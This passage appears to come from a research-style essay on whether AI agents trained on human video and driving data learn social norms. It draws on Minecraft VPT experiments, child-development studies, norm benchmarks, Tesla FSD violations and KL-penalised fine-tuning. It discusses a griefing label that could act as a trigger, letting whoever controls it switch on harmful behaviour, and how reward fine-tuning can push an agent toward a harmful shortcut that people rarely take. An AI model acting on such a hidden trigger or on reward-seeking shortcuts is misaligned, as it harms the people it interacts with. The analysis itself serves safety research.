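Victims can also be poor models for an agent to copy. Kim and Tsvetkova compared the order of events in PUBG with randomly reshuffled versions. They found evidence that cheating spread to players who had both watched cheaters and been killed by them, more than once in each case. Neither experience was enough by itself. Footage of people responding to misconduct may therefore include some who join in, and a developer who kept it would need to label the responses as well as the original offence.

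Labelling clips as griefing also creates a risk. If an agent learns to act differently depending on the label, a developer can set the label to "no" before release, but anyone who gains control of that setting can change it to "yes" and have an agent that learned griefing from real examples.

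## Whether video shows social norms without the commentary found in text

A person can label a clip as griefing only if they already know which acts other players object to. An agent that could learn this from the footage wouldn't need the labels. But footage shows what people do, and people mostly express praise, blame and reasons in speech or writing.

### Common conduct and approved conduct

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that descriptive norms (what most people do) and injunctive norms (what people approve or disapprove of) motivate people differently. Descriptive norms give people a useful clue to what works, while injunctive norms motivate them because approval can lead to reward and disapproval to punishment. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of.

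To separate them, the researchers put a handbill on the windscreen of every car in part of a hospital car park that had no bins. They watched whether 139 returning visitors dropped it on the ground. On the way to the car, each visitor passed an accomplice, who either dropped a handbill or walked by. The table shows how many visitors littered.

| | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplice walked by | 14% | 32% |
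| Accomplice dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

People disapproved of littering throughout, yet the littering rate ranged from 6% to 54%. We therefore can't infer whether people approve of an act from how often they do it in a recording.

On the clean floor, visitors who saw someone litter were less likely to litter themselves, though the drop was not statistically significant by itself. Cialdini and colleagues think the lone handbill drew attention to how clean everyone else had kept the place. But a 2021 replication described in FORRT's *Social Norms* found that even one piece of litter can encourage more. There is better evidence that a generally dirty floor encourages littering.

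Injunctive norms also seem to carry over better to new places. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* reports that drawing people's attention to the norm against littering reduced littering on both clean and dirty ground, even after they had moved somewhere else. Drawing their attention to what others did had a much less general effect. An agent that learned only descriptive norms might therefore lack the part of human norm-following that transfers best. The comparison is loose, though, because the people in these experiments already knew both kinds of norm.

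### What silent footage can reveal about a chest

Suppose a Minecraft player enters a house, takes iron ingots from a chest and leaves. The video looks the same whether the player owns the chest, has a friend's permission to take them or is stealing.

The rest of the recording might help. The owner could run in and attack the player, or the player could put the iron back and leave a gift beside it, as if to apologise. The player could also hesitate at the door until the neighbours had gone. But each of these clues is ambiguous, since friends stage mock fights and a player may hesitate because they have forgotten where the iron is.

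Other people's reactions are probably the best of these clues. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* distinguishes norms from mere regularities by their social consequences, since people approve of those who conform and punish those who don't. It also matters who reacts. An owner who fights back may only want the iron back, but if a passer-by who has lost nothing makes the player return it, a rule is a more likely explanation. *The emergence of human prosociality* similarly treats enforcement by an unaffected observer as a sign that the observer cares about the group's way of doing things. It adds that people who follow a norm may be committed to it or may only want to avoid punishment. Either motive could explain footage of a player leaving a chest alone.

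VPT's training footage would have contained few such reactions, because it came mostly from people playing alone. Many of the chests they opened would have been their own or in computer-generated villages, where no human owner could object.

### Inferring a rule from what people avoid

When people don't do something they could do and would benefit from, a rule may be the reason, but inferring the rule depends on knowing what they wanted. Suppose ten players walk past an unlocked chest of diamonds and none of them opens it. If each player would open it half the time without a rule and 5% of the time with one, each player who walks past multiplies the odds of a rule by $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. Ten players multiply the odds by about 600. If the chest holds only dirt, and players would open it 5% of the time with or without a rule, their walking past is no evidence of one.

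Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that reason in this way. The agents gather apples on a grid, where a river needs regular cleaning and coloured areas mark each agent's territory. A newcomer watches three experienced agents that follow five norms, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. The newcomer considers 68 possible norms and updates its belief in each one, $\nu$, after seeing an action $a$ in state $s$:

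$$P(\nu \mid a, s) \propto \pi(a \mid s, \nu)\,P(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid s, \nu) \propto \exp\left(Q^{\nu}(s, a)\right).$$

$Q^{\nu}(s,a)$ is the value of the action to an agent that pursues its own interests while following the norm. Passing up apples the agent could have eaten is therefore evidence of a norm against eating them.

After 300 time steps, the newcomer was at least 95% confident in 83% of the real norms, on average. Earlier methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps. However, only 32% of the norms it was this confident in were real. It identified about four of the five real norms and wrongly inferred about nine others. The share of its confident inferences that were wrong grew with more observation. After a quarter of the time, it had identified only 25% of the real norms, but 47% of the norms it was confident in were real.

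One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents had never moved in those conditions because their cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. Other errors were real norms with the wrong threshold. The newcomer also tended to miss farmers' real duty to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, and when they failed to pay, the newcomer often concluded that the duty did not exist.

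These results depend on giving the newcomer a lot of help. The newcomer assumes that everyone shares the same norms and acts as if certain of them. It also starts with the list of possible norms and a fairly accurate model of the game and the other agents, and it sees every action. The territories are visible, so the newcomer never faces the problem of the unmarked chest. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left out punishment, which they expect would provide further evidence that a norm exists.

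A behavioural clone can copy what people avoid, even though it has no list of possible rules and isn't trained to work out why they avoid it. Copying is enough while situations stay familiar. If players leave a neighbour's chests alone, a good clone that can recognise those chests will too. But it may not leave a neighbour's horse alone if the footage contains no horses.

### Children who infer a rule from one act

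Young children infer rules from much less evidence. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), 48 three-year-olds watched an adult take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. A puppet then moved the shell slightly differently. The researchers counted how often children objected, for example by telling the puppet that this was the wrong way to do it.

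Each child had four chances to object. Children objected 0.94 times on average when the adult had shown them the action, 0.81 times when they had seen a stranger do it on purpose, and 0.19 times when the stranger had done it by accident. An earlier experiment with more tool-like objects gave the same pattern. Children usually didn't object, which Schmidt and colleagues suggest may be partly due to shyness. But the difference between deliberate and accidental acts shows that they weren't just objecting to anything unfamiliar.

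These children defended a rule that did not exist. The adult had made up the action on the spot, so the children must have inferred a rule because they were ready to see one. Children can learn norms quickly from watching partly because they expect to find them, but this expectation also leads them to invent some. Behavioural cloning has no such built-in expectation. Adding one might help an agent learn real norms from less footage, but it could also lead the agent to infer many false ones, as happened with Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer.

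*Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) came closer to testing learning from footage, because its 44 children watched recordings. Four adults opened a box with a slow method, and then a fifth used a quicker one. Depending on the recording, the group praised the fifth adult, objected or did not react. Given three such boxes, the children first tried the majority's method on an average of 2.91 boxes after praise, 2.81 after objections and 2.45 after no reaction.

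The group's approval of the quicker method thus had no apparent effect on whether children used it, even though the recordings included speech, nods and a thumbs-up. With 11 children per group, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also measured only what the children did, and they may have understood the approval but copied the majority anyway. Even so, a learner won't necessarily act on reactions that are clear in the footage.

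### Tests of models on pictures and video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models can tell what a person should do next in a first-person video. It has 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips. The model chooses the best of five actions and the best justification for it, and gets credit only if both are right. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the duty to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The best answer is for the hiker to go to dry ground first.

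People scored 92.4%, while the best model in the June 2025 results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3%. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may now be smaller. The human score is high partly because two people checked each question and the team rejected 58% of the clips and questions it started with.

Seeing the video clearly helped GPT-4o, which scored 17.7% with only the questions, 21.0% with a written description of the scene and 39.8% with the video. However, the team had removed questions that models could answer without the video, which lowers the questions-only score. Another AI model wrote the descriptions, so they may have left out details that a careful human observer would mention. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 41.5% from these descriptions alone, slightly better than GPT-4o did with the video.

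In a sample of 100 questions, poor judgement about norms caused over 70% of the models' errors and misperception caused under 25%. The models received one frame per second, which is enough to show a person stuck in mud but could miss a brief hesitation.

All these models had also learned from large amounts of text, so their scores can't show what a model could learn from video alone. VPT could not take the test because it doesn't read questions or answer in words. Researchers would have to watch its behavior instead, such as whether it opened a chest less often when another player was standing beside it.

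Other tests give models some of the missing commentary. *VideoNorms* (2025) gives a model a video clip, its transcript and a norm stated in words, and has the model judge whether the people in the clip follow or break the norm. This tests whether a model can apply a norm, which it could do well without being able to discover the norm from behaviour.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) presented stories about five norms both as text and as comic strips. Models reasoned better about the text. They had particular trouble with stories in which some bystanders failed to punish a person who broke a norm. These stories require a model to recognise the offence, the punishment and the bystanders who did nothing. This is a bad sign for learning norms from silent footage, where people's reactions are probably the best evidence. But comic strips omit the movement that video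 shows, and the researchers think models may also have had trouble following the order of events.

Some norms may be impossible to show in a picture. *NormViz* (2026), a benchmark built from pairs of generated images, rates how well a viewer could understand a cultural norm by sight. Its lowest rating is for norms that no amount of context would make visible. A promise to return a borrowed pickaxe by Friday is probably one of these, since a late return looks the same as an on-time one.

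### Adding text and speech

Text can state a norm that people constantly break. A driving manual says to stop completely at a stop sign, even if footage shows many drivers rolling through. Stories are especially useful because they can include both an act and a judgment of it. A silent film might show only a boy picking apples, while a children's story can also explain that the tree belongs to a neighbour, why the boy took the apples and how ashamed he felt.

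Video can show norms that people follow without stating them. Few people write down how far to stand from a stranger at a cash machine, or when to step aside on a staircase, but video often shows people doing these things. Rezaei and colleagues argue that web data contain few examples of reasoning about such physical norms. Text can also misrepresent ordinary conduct, because people are more likely to write about a theft than about property that nobody touched.

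A learner could use both text and video. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the initial probabilities of different norms, which the learner would then revise by watching people. For the chest, text would supply the rule against stealing, and video could show which players normally use it. Text would also lower the initial probability of some false norms, such as the one about standing still beside a dirty river.

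Video with speech falls between video without commentary and text. Baker and colleagues had closed captions for about 17,000 hours of their Minecraft footage. They fine-tuned a smaller version of VPT on this footage, giving it the frames and captions from 30-second clips. They then gave the agent sentences such as "I'm going to chop wood" and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes for each sentence.

The words had some effect. The agent travelled further when told to explore or find water, and collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them. But the words could not steer it to gather flowers or hunt, and videos of its play showed no convincing sign that it tried to build a house when asked. When the sentence asked for a wooden pickaxe and the agent had the materials for a stronger stone one, it often made the stone one, as players usually would.

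The experiment tested requests rather than norms, but the pickaxe result matters for both. An injunctive norm is most useful when it goes against common practice, and in that situation the words failed to guide the model. A larger model trained on more captions would probably follow them better, but it would still need to connect an act with a judgement that might come much later. In this experiment, each piece of video came with only the captions from its own 30 seconds, plus one line before and one after.

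Another problem with using commentary this way is that the agent learns which actions accompany which words, not whether the speaker approves of the actions. A player who says "I really shouldn't be doing this" is often about to do it. If such remarks usually accompany theft in the footage, giving the agent that sentence would make it more likely to empty the chest.

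## Driving systems trained on human driving

Drivers regularly break traffic laws on camera, so a car that learns by copying them may need to learn the law another way. Cars are also the main example of machines trained on human behaviour already operating among strangers in public.

In end-to-end driving, one neural network takes in camera images and outputs steering, braking and acceleration, or a short path for the car to follow. In an older system, separate programs might find the lanes, identify a sign and look up what the car must do. To make such a car wait longer at a junction, an engineer can change the line of code that sets the wait. An end-to-end network has no such line, so the engineer has to change the training data or the penalties used in training.

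Tesla made this change in its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person watches the road. InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* reports that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had almost none of it.

Cars can record the driver's steering and pedal use alongside the video, so developers don't need an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions. Most of the evidence from cars is therefore about behavioural cloning on recorded actions, often mixed with other training. FDM-1 is closer to video pretraining, but its drive round a block in San Francisco was only a demonstration.

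### What imitation alone got wrong

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service, tried to clone human driving. Their network only chose the car's path. A separate perception system processed the sensor data, and a separate controller drove the car along the path. Even with this help and 30 million examples, cloning alone could not handle complex situations.

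A likely reason is that small errors build up, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis. The team therefore added altered examples, in which the car had strayed from the path the person drove. They also added penalties for undesirable events, such as collisions, and for failing to make progress. In outline, training minimised

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{events}},$$

where $L_{\text{imitation}}$ measures the difference from the human driver, $L_{\text{events}}$ penalises the undesirable outcomes, and $\lambda$ sets how much they matter. The altered examples made the second term useful, because good drivers almost never show a network what a collision looks like. With these changes, the network handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car.

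*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), also from Waymo, reports on a policy trained on over 100,000 miles of city driving. The researchers grouped test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone could do well in the easy scenarios, which were thoroughly covered in the recordings. Adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by over 38%.

Both projects kept imitation but added an explicit list of things for the network to avoid. Their results suggest that such a list is needed in the situations where a mistake matters most, although supporters of imitation hope to do without one.

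### The rolling stop

Until a recall in 2022, some Teslas rolled through stop signs without fully stopping, as many American drivers do. The recall documents describe this as a feature that Tesla designed, which suggests that the cars didn't pick it up from human driving.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes "rolling stop", a feature that the company introduced in October 2020 and users could switch on in the settings. It let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the car was already moving below that speed, visibility was good, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were detected nearby. Every road into the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Tesla decided to disable the feature after two meetings with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway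 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no collisions linked to the feature.

Tesla's engineers chose those conditions and that speed, possibly with human drivers in mind, and the car carried out their design. The recall is therefore evidence of what Tesla thought acceptable, not of what a network learns from footage.

Version 12, which learned far more of its driving from examples, provides better evidence. During Musk's test drive, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy cited company data showing that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, a figure that must depend heavily on how strictly Tesla defined a stop. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Even so, InsideEVs reports that at one stop sign the car slowed down but drove over the painted line without stopping.

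If Elluswamy's figure is right, an exact clone would stop fully at one sign in 200. Collecting more ordinary driving would leave that rate unchanged. Suppose developers instead gave each full stop $w$ times the weight of a rolling stop in training. The clone's rate of full stops would be

$$\frac{0.005\,w}{0.005\,w + 0.995}.$$

$w$ would have to be about 1,800 for the car to stop nine times out of ten, and about 19,700 for it to stop 99 times out of 100. With values that large, the developers are teaching the car a rule, and human driving only supplies examples of how to follow it smoothly.

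Stop signs still caused trouble in later tests. Tesla's *Article 39* presents the company's evidence for approval in Europe, including repeated drives on set routes in six cities in 2025. A safety driver took over when necessary to keep the driving safe or legal. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Tests | Passed without the driver taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to trams | 1,181 | 100% |
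| Giving way at cycle lanes | 7,108 | 99.9% |
| Pedestrian crossings | 47,474 | 99.7% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 97.5% |
| Motorway exits | 861 | 94.1% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 92.9% |
| Keeping out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 92.9% |

The two lowest pass rates are for rules that human drivers often break, as one would expect if the car had copied human driving. But motorway exits have the next lowest, and missing an exit is a mistake rather than a habit. Bus lanes can also be hard to identify because their markings and hours differ between cities. The pass rates give some support to the idea that the car copied human habits, but low rates could also come from signs or markings that are hard to recognise.

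### Whom the cars copy

Tesla tells regulators whose approval it needs that its network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists predictability and attention to traffic rules among the properties that emerge naturally from this learning. This is very close to the safety argument for video-pretrained agents.

Tesla's cars copy a selected group of drivers, though. In Europe, trained operators drove about two million miles manually to provide high-quality training data, which Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data. Musk said on his test drive that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Trained operators, like the BASALT contractors who were told not to harm villages, probably behave better than ordinary people do when nobody is checking.

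Selecting good drivers can't remove a habit that good drivers share. If nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, Tesla also has to select for the specific behavior it wants or give instructions about it, for example by keeping only clips in which the car stops.

FSD differs from average human driving in some measurable ways. Tesla reports that cars using FSD accelerate harshly 83% to 95% less often, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. They also take bends hard 55% to 75% less often and signal more. These differences would make FSD easy to tell from a typical Tesla owner, and most passengers would probably prefer its driving.

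Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in the same comparison group. The company acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic density, weather or time of day, so drivers may just be using FSD in easier conditions. A person was also supervising the system and deserves some of the credit for avoided collisions.

Wayve, a London company, takes a similar approach to Tesla's, with one network that learns largely from recorded driving. Far fewer cars run its software, so there is less public evidence about how they behave. Waymo relies less on imitation, and in its published research it supplements human recordings with explicit penalties and rewards. Its cars use laser sensors, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras. All three companies combine imitation with other methods, and outsiders can't tell how much each method contributes to a particular manoeuvre.

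Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop signs in Atlanta and Austin, an offence human drivers also commit. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025, but NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. The cause isn't known, and the similarity to human offences doesn't show that the cars learned the behaviour from people.

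### Violations under investigation

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. In its opening summary, NHTSA (2025) counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Twenty-three people were hurt and nobody died. The reports mostly describe cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes.

The red-light group consisted of 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports that Tesla had to file. The group involving oncoming lanes or wrong-way turns had 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports. Another group of 11 reports involved cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some complaints fall into more than one group.

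In a letter to Tesla that December, NHTSA (2025) cited 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Only 44 of October's 58 incidents came from complaints, so the number of complaints had grown by 18 in two months. Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compares the 62 complaints with all 58 incidents, which makes the increase look like four. Publicity about the investigation may have encouraged some owners to complain. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions.

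NHTSA has also looked into crashes in fog, glare and other conditions in which Tesla's cameras failed to detect hazards and the software did not quickly alert the driver, according to WTOP News' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). After receiving a petition, NHTSA (2026) opened a separate review of the claim that Tesla's self-driving taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) notes that this review isn't a formal defect investigation and doesn't imply that Tesla broke the law.

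| Subject | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FSD: red lights, oncoming lanes, wrong use of lanes | 80 complaints and reports by December 2025 | Still pending in October 2026, according to La Opinión |
| FSD: poor visibility | Nine crashes, 3.2 million cars covered | NHTSA moved it to a more serious stage in March 2026 |
| Tesla robotaxis: speeding in school zones | Four incidents, no crashes, about 1,000 cars covered | Decision due by 21 January 2027 |
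| Waymo: stopped school buses | Most incidents came after the update | NHTSA is checking whether the update worked |

These counts show that learning from selected human driving has not removed serious violations. They can't be used to compare how often FSD and human drivers break rules, because owners may not report that FSD started to run a red light if they braked in time, and human drivers don't report their own violations.

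### Keeping up with traffic

If everyone on a motorway is driving at 120 km/h, a car that keeps to a limit of 100 may force others to brake or overtake. Speeding slightly could then be safer than obeying the limit. Tesla used a version of this argument when it asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic.

To support the request, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments when its European test cars were exceeding the speed limit with other vehicles nearby, then excluded those in very slow traffic, leaving 680. FSD was travelling at or below the median speed of surrounding vehicles in 98% of these. It exceeded the median in the other 12, but was never faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla adds that following the speed of traffic helps when the system has the wrong speed limit.

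The test shows that FSD kept to the descriptive norm for speed, but not that this was safe, because the median driver is speeding if most of the surrounding drivers are. The Swedish Transport Administration raised the larger objection in a letter to the EU committee that will vote on FSD. It argued that systematic speeding by automated cars could undermine both the law and the safety benefits expected from automation, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026).

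Unlike one speeding driver, a large fleet of cars that always match traffic could also help preserve whatever speed human drivers had settled on. A person who keeps to the limit on a narrow road slows down everyone behind, and these cars would never do that.

The argument for matching the speed of traffic is reasonable on a fast road, where large speed differences are dangerous. It is much weaker on a street with a 30 km/h limit, where a slow car causes little danger and people may be crossing. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car at 44 km/h needs more than twice the distance to brake as one at 30 km/h.

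FSD also has a "speed offset", a programmed option like the old rolling stop, which lets the driver choose a margin above the speed limit. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) called for the EU to reject two of FSD's speed functions, and its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) argues that the offset is illegal. Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch regulator RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the largest margin from 50% to 10%. This lowered the highest speed the margin allows on a 30 km/h street from 45 to 33 km/h. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* adds that the margin now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and that Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), EU countries might vote on approval on 15 December.

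Regulators have twice led Tesla to restrict a common human driving habit in its software. Both times, the company could change a setting. If a network had learned to speed from human drivers, fixing this would require new training or a separate limit on what the network could do.

### What other road users expect

A car that obeys the law can surprise people who expect it to drive as they do. Suppose two cars are approaching a stop sign at 5.6 mph, about 2.5 metres per second, with three metres between them. The driver behind expects the front car to roll through and looks left for traffic. If the front car stops abruptly and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to notice, the rear car would cover 3.75 metres in that time, which is enough to hit the front car.

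Companies that test automated cars in California must report collisions, and a common kind is a human driver hitting the automated car from behind. Cautious cars may cause some of these collisions by surprising people, but a car that spends much of its day in slow city traffic would have many of them anyway, and some of the drivers behind would have hit a human-driven car too. A fair comparison would need human drivers on the same roads at the same times. It would also need to count near misses, since the driver behind an unexpected stop usually brakes hard and avoids a collision.

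Drivers can learn that a recognisable robotaxi always stops, even if law-abiding cars surprise people at first. The observer at the junction could similarly learn which way the machine turned.

Pedestrians need to know whether a car will let them cross. Braking early shows them that it will, whereas a car that waits until the last safe moment may stop just as reliably but leave them standing on the kerb. A driving system could learn to brake early by copying considerate drivers, without anyone specifying that behaviour.

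The driver supervising a car also has to predict what it will do. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD's violations are too unexpected for even an attentive driver to prevent. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning, and some lane changes into oncoming traffic apparently left little time to react. These drivers had a better view of the car's behaviour than any pedestrian, so their surprise counts against the claim that imitation makes a car predictable. The complaints are weak evidence of how often drivers are surprised, because those who saw a mistake coming and took over had less reason to complain.

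### Copied, programmed or misperceived

The Belgian road safety group Johanna.be tested Tesla's FSD over about 400 km in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on most of the tested 30 km/h stretches, averaging 44 km/h. It also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal. However, it was generally cautious and courteous around cyclists and pedestrians, and often gave way before it had to.

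The car was polite but drove too fast, much like an ordinary decent driver, but its average speed of 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone could have come from copying human drivers, from confusion about the limit or from a setting. The screen often showed a limit of 50 km/h, even while it showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h sign. If the system was using the 50 km/h limit, it would have treated 44 km/h as legal. The 50% speed margin available at the time would also have allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

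A car is more likely to have learned a violation from human drivers if they commit it often. Many drivers exceed a 30 km/h limit, so a car trained to imitate them would have plenty of examples. Very few deliberately drive into oncoming traffic, so a car that does so has more likely misread the road.

The red-light cases are harder to interpret. In some of NHTSA's cases, the car stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red. Drivers in most US states are allowed to do this when turning right, so a network might have learned to do it in situations where it is illegal. Alternatively, it might have responded to a green light for another lane. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a problem with that junction's layout or signals more than a general tendency to run red lights. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem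 there.

In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for information that could distinguish some of these causes. For each crash, it asked which signals and markings the system had identified, whether it had identified them correctly, whether they conflicted with its map, and what it planned to do. If the system identified a red light as green, the fault was in perception. If it correctly identified a red light and planned to go anyway, copying human drivers would become a more plausible explanation, although a fault in later training could produce the same behavior.

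Even these records are harder to interpret when the system is an end-to-end network, because the picture on the driver's screen may not show everything that affected the steering. A more direct test would replay the recorded approach with only the colour of the light changed. If the network planned the same movement for red and green, it was probably ignoring the light. To find out whether it learned this from people, Tesla would have to search the training clips for similar behaviour and retrain the network without those clips.

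The public can seldom check this. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla is the only company in the market to withhold the details of all its automated-driving crashes. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents published in NHTSA's inquiry into poor visibility were either fully blacked out or contained Tesla's requests to black them out. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same difficulty with records of deaths. Its count also combines FSD with Autopilot, a separate driver-assistance system.

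Sometimes it isn't clear whether the software was driving. In October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed this.

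## Experiments with reinforcement fine-tuning

Agents in games and simulators are easier to study than commercial cars, because researchers can compare an agent before and after fine-tuning, or repeat the training with one thing changed. Reinforcement fine-tuning is a demanding test of whether humanlike dispositions last, because it favours whatever behaviour earns more reward, whether or not a person would do it.

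### VPT and the diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned a VPT agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. This requires a long sequence of items, from logs and stone tools to iron and finally diamonds, which lie deep underground near lava. The agent earned reward for obtaining each item by any method, up to roughly the number a person would need. All the logs together were worth 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and each diamond pickaxe 8.

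The team took a smaller version of VPT, trained it further by behavioral cloning on videos of players starting new worlds, and then ran about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes of reinforcement learning. The table compares the resulting agent with human players who had the same objective.

| Item | Fine-tuned agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of episodes | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
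| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent matched or beat people at the first two items, but it behaved differently. People who found diamonds went on to make the pickaxe about four times in five, while the agent did so about one time in eight. The team had rewarded the agent for collecting torches and coal because people find them useful, but it rarely placed the torches or burned the coal as fuel. It sometimes burned its old wooden pickaxes instead. Nobody counted how often the agent did these things before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether it lost human habits or never had them.

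Throughout training, a KL penalty discouraged the agent's policy from diverging from a frozen copy of the starting policy, in order to preserve skills. VPT's pretraining videos showed players smelting iron, for example, but the agent couldn't practise this until it had learned all the earlier steps, and by then it might have forgotten how. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. That run also used a learning rate about a seventh as high, so the comparison changed two things at once. But the researchers had picked the best of five rates for it, and at the standard rate the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs.

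The team initially gave the penalty a weight of 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, which reduced it to about 0.027. Baker and colleagues explain that this schedule protects the agent's skills early on and eventually lets it maximise reward, however much its behaviour has to change. The penalty was therefore not meant to keep the agent humanlike, and the team did not measure whether it did.

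One such measurement would take little work because the trained agents and the contractors' recordings are public. Anyone could compare how well the agent predicts human players' actions before and after fine-tuning.

Attempts to change the fine-tuned agent's behaviour with new rewards have had mixed results. When rewarded for staying alive and exploring, it learned to avoid drowning, falls and night-time monsters. When rewarded for the steps towards an iron sword, it either kept its old behaviour or wandered at random across a wide range of penalty weights. The effects of earlier training can therefore be hard to change, but this agent had been trained to pursue diamonds as well as to imitate people.

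### What a KL penalty allows

For a single decision, it is possible to work out exactly how far a penalised agent will move. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ after imitation, $r(a)$ its reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The usual form of the problem is to choose new probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}, \qquad \sum_a \pi(a) = 1.$$

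At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $r(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$ has the same value for every action. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

Suppose people take a harmful shortcut once in 1,000 times, and it earns 1 point more than anything else. With $\beta = 0.2$, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the shortcut by $e^5 \approx 148$, and the agent takes it about 13% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and the agent takes it about 96% of the time. A larger reward would raise the odds further, since a KL penalty, unlike a quantilizer, doesn't cap how much more likely an action can become.

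If two actions earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Human habits that don't reduce reward should therefore survive, while an agent gradually loses those that do. This weakens the safety argument, because people usually need norms most where breaking them would benefit the person who does it. Few habits also leave reward entirely unaffected. VPT's training discounted later rewards by 0.1% per action, so a one-second pause to look around made all later rewards worth about 2% less.

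VPT's penalty actually measured the divergence in the opposite direction, with the old policy's probabilities as the weights:

$$\beta\sum_a \pi_0(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a)}{\mu - r(a)},$$

where $\mu$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This form charges the agent for giving up things it used to do, which suits the purpose of preserving skills. It charges much less for taking up something new. The table shows how often the agent would take the harmful shortcut under each form.

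| $\beta$ | Usual form | VPT's form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |

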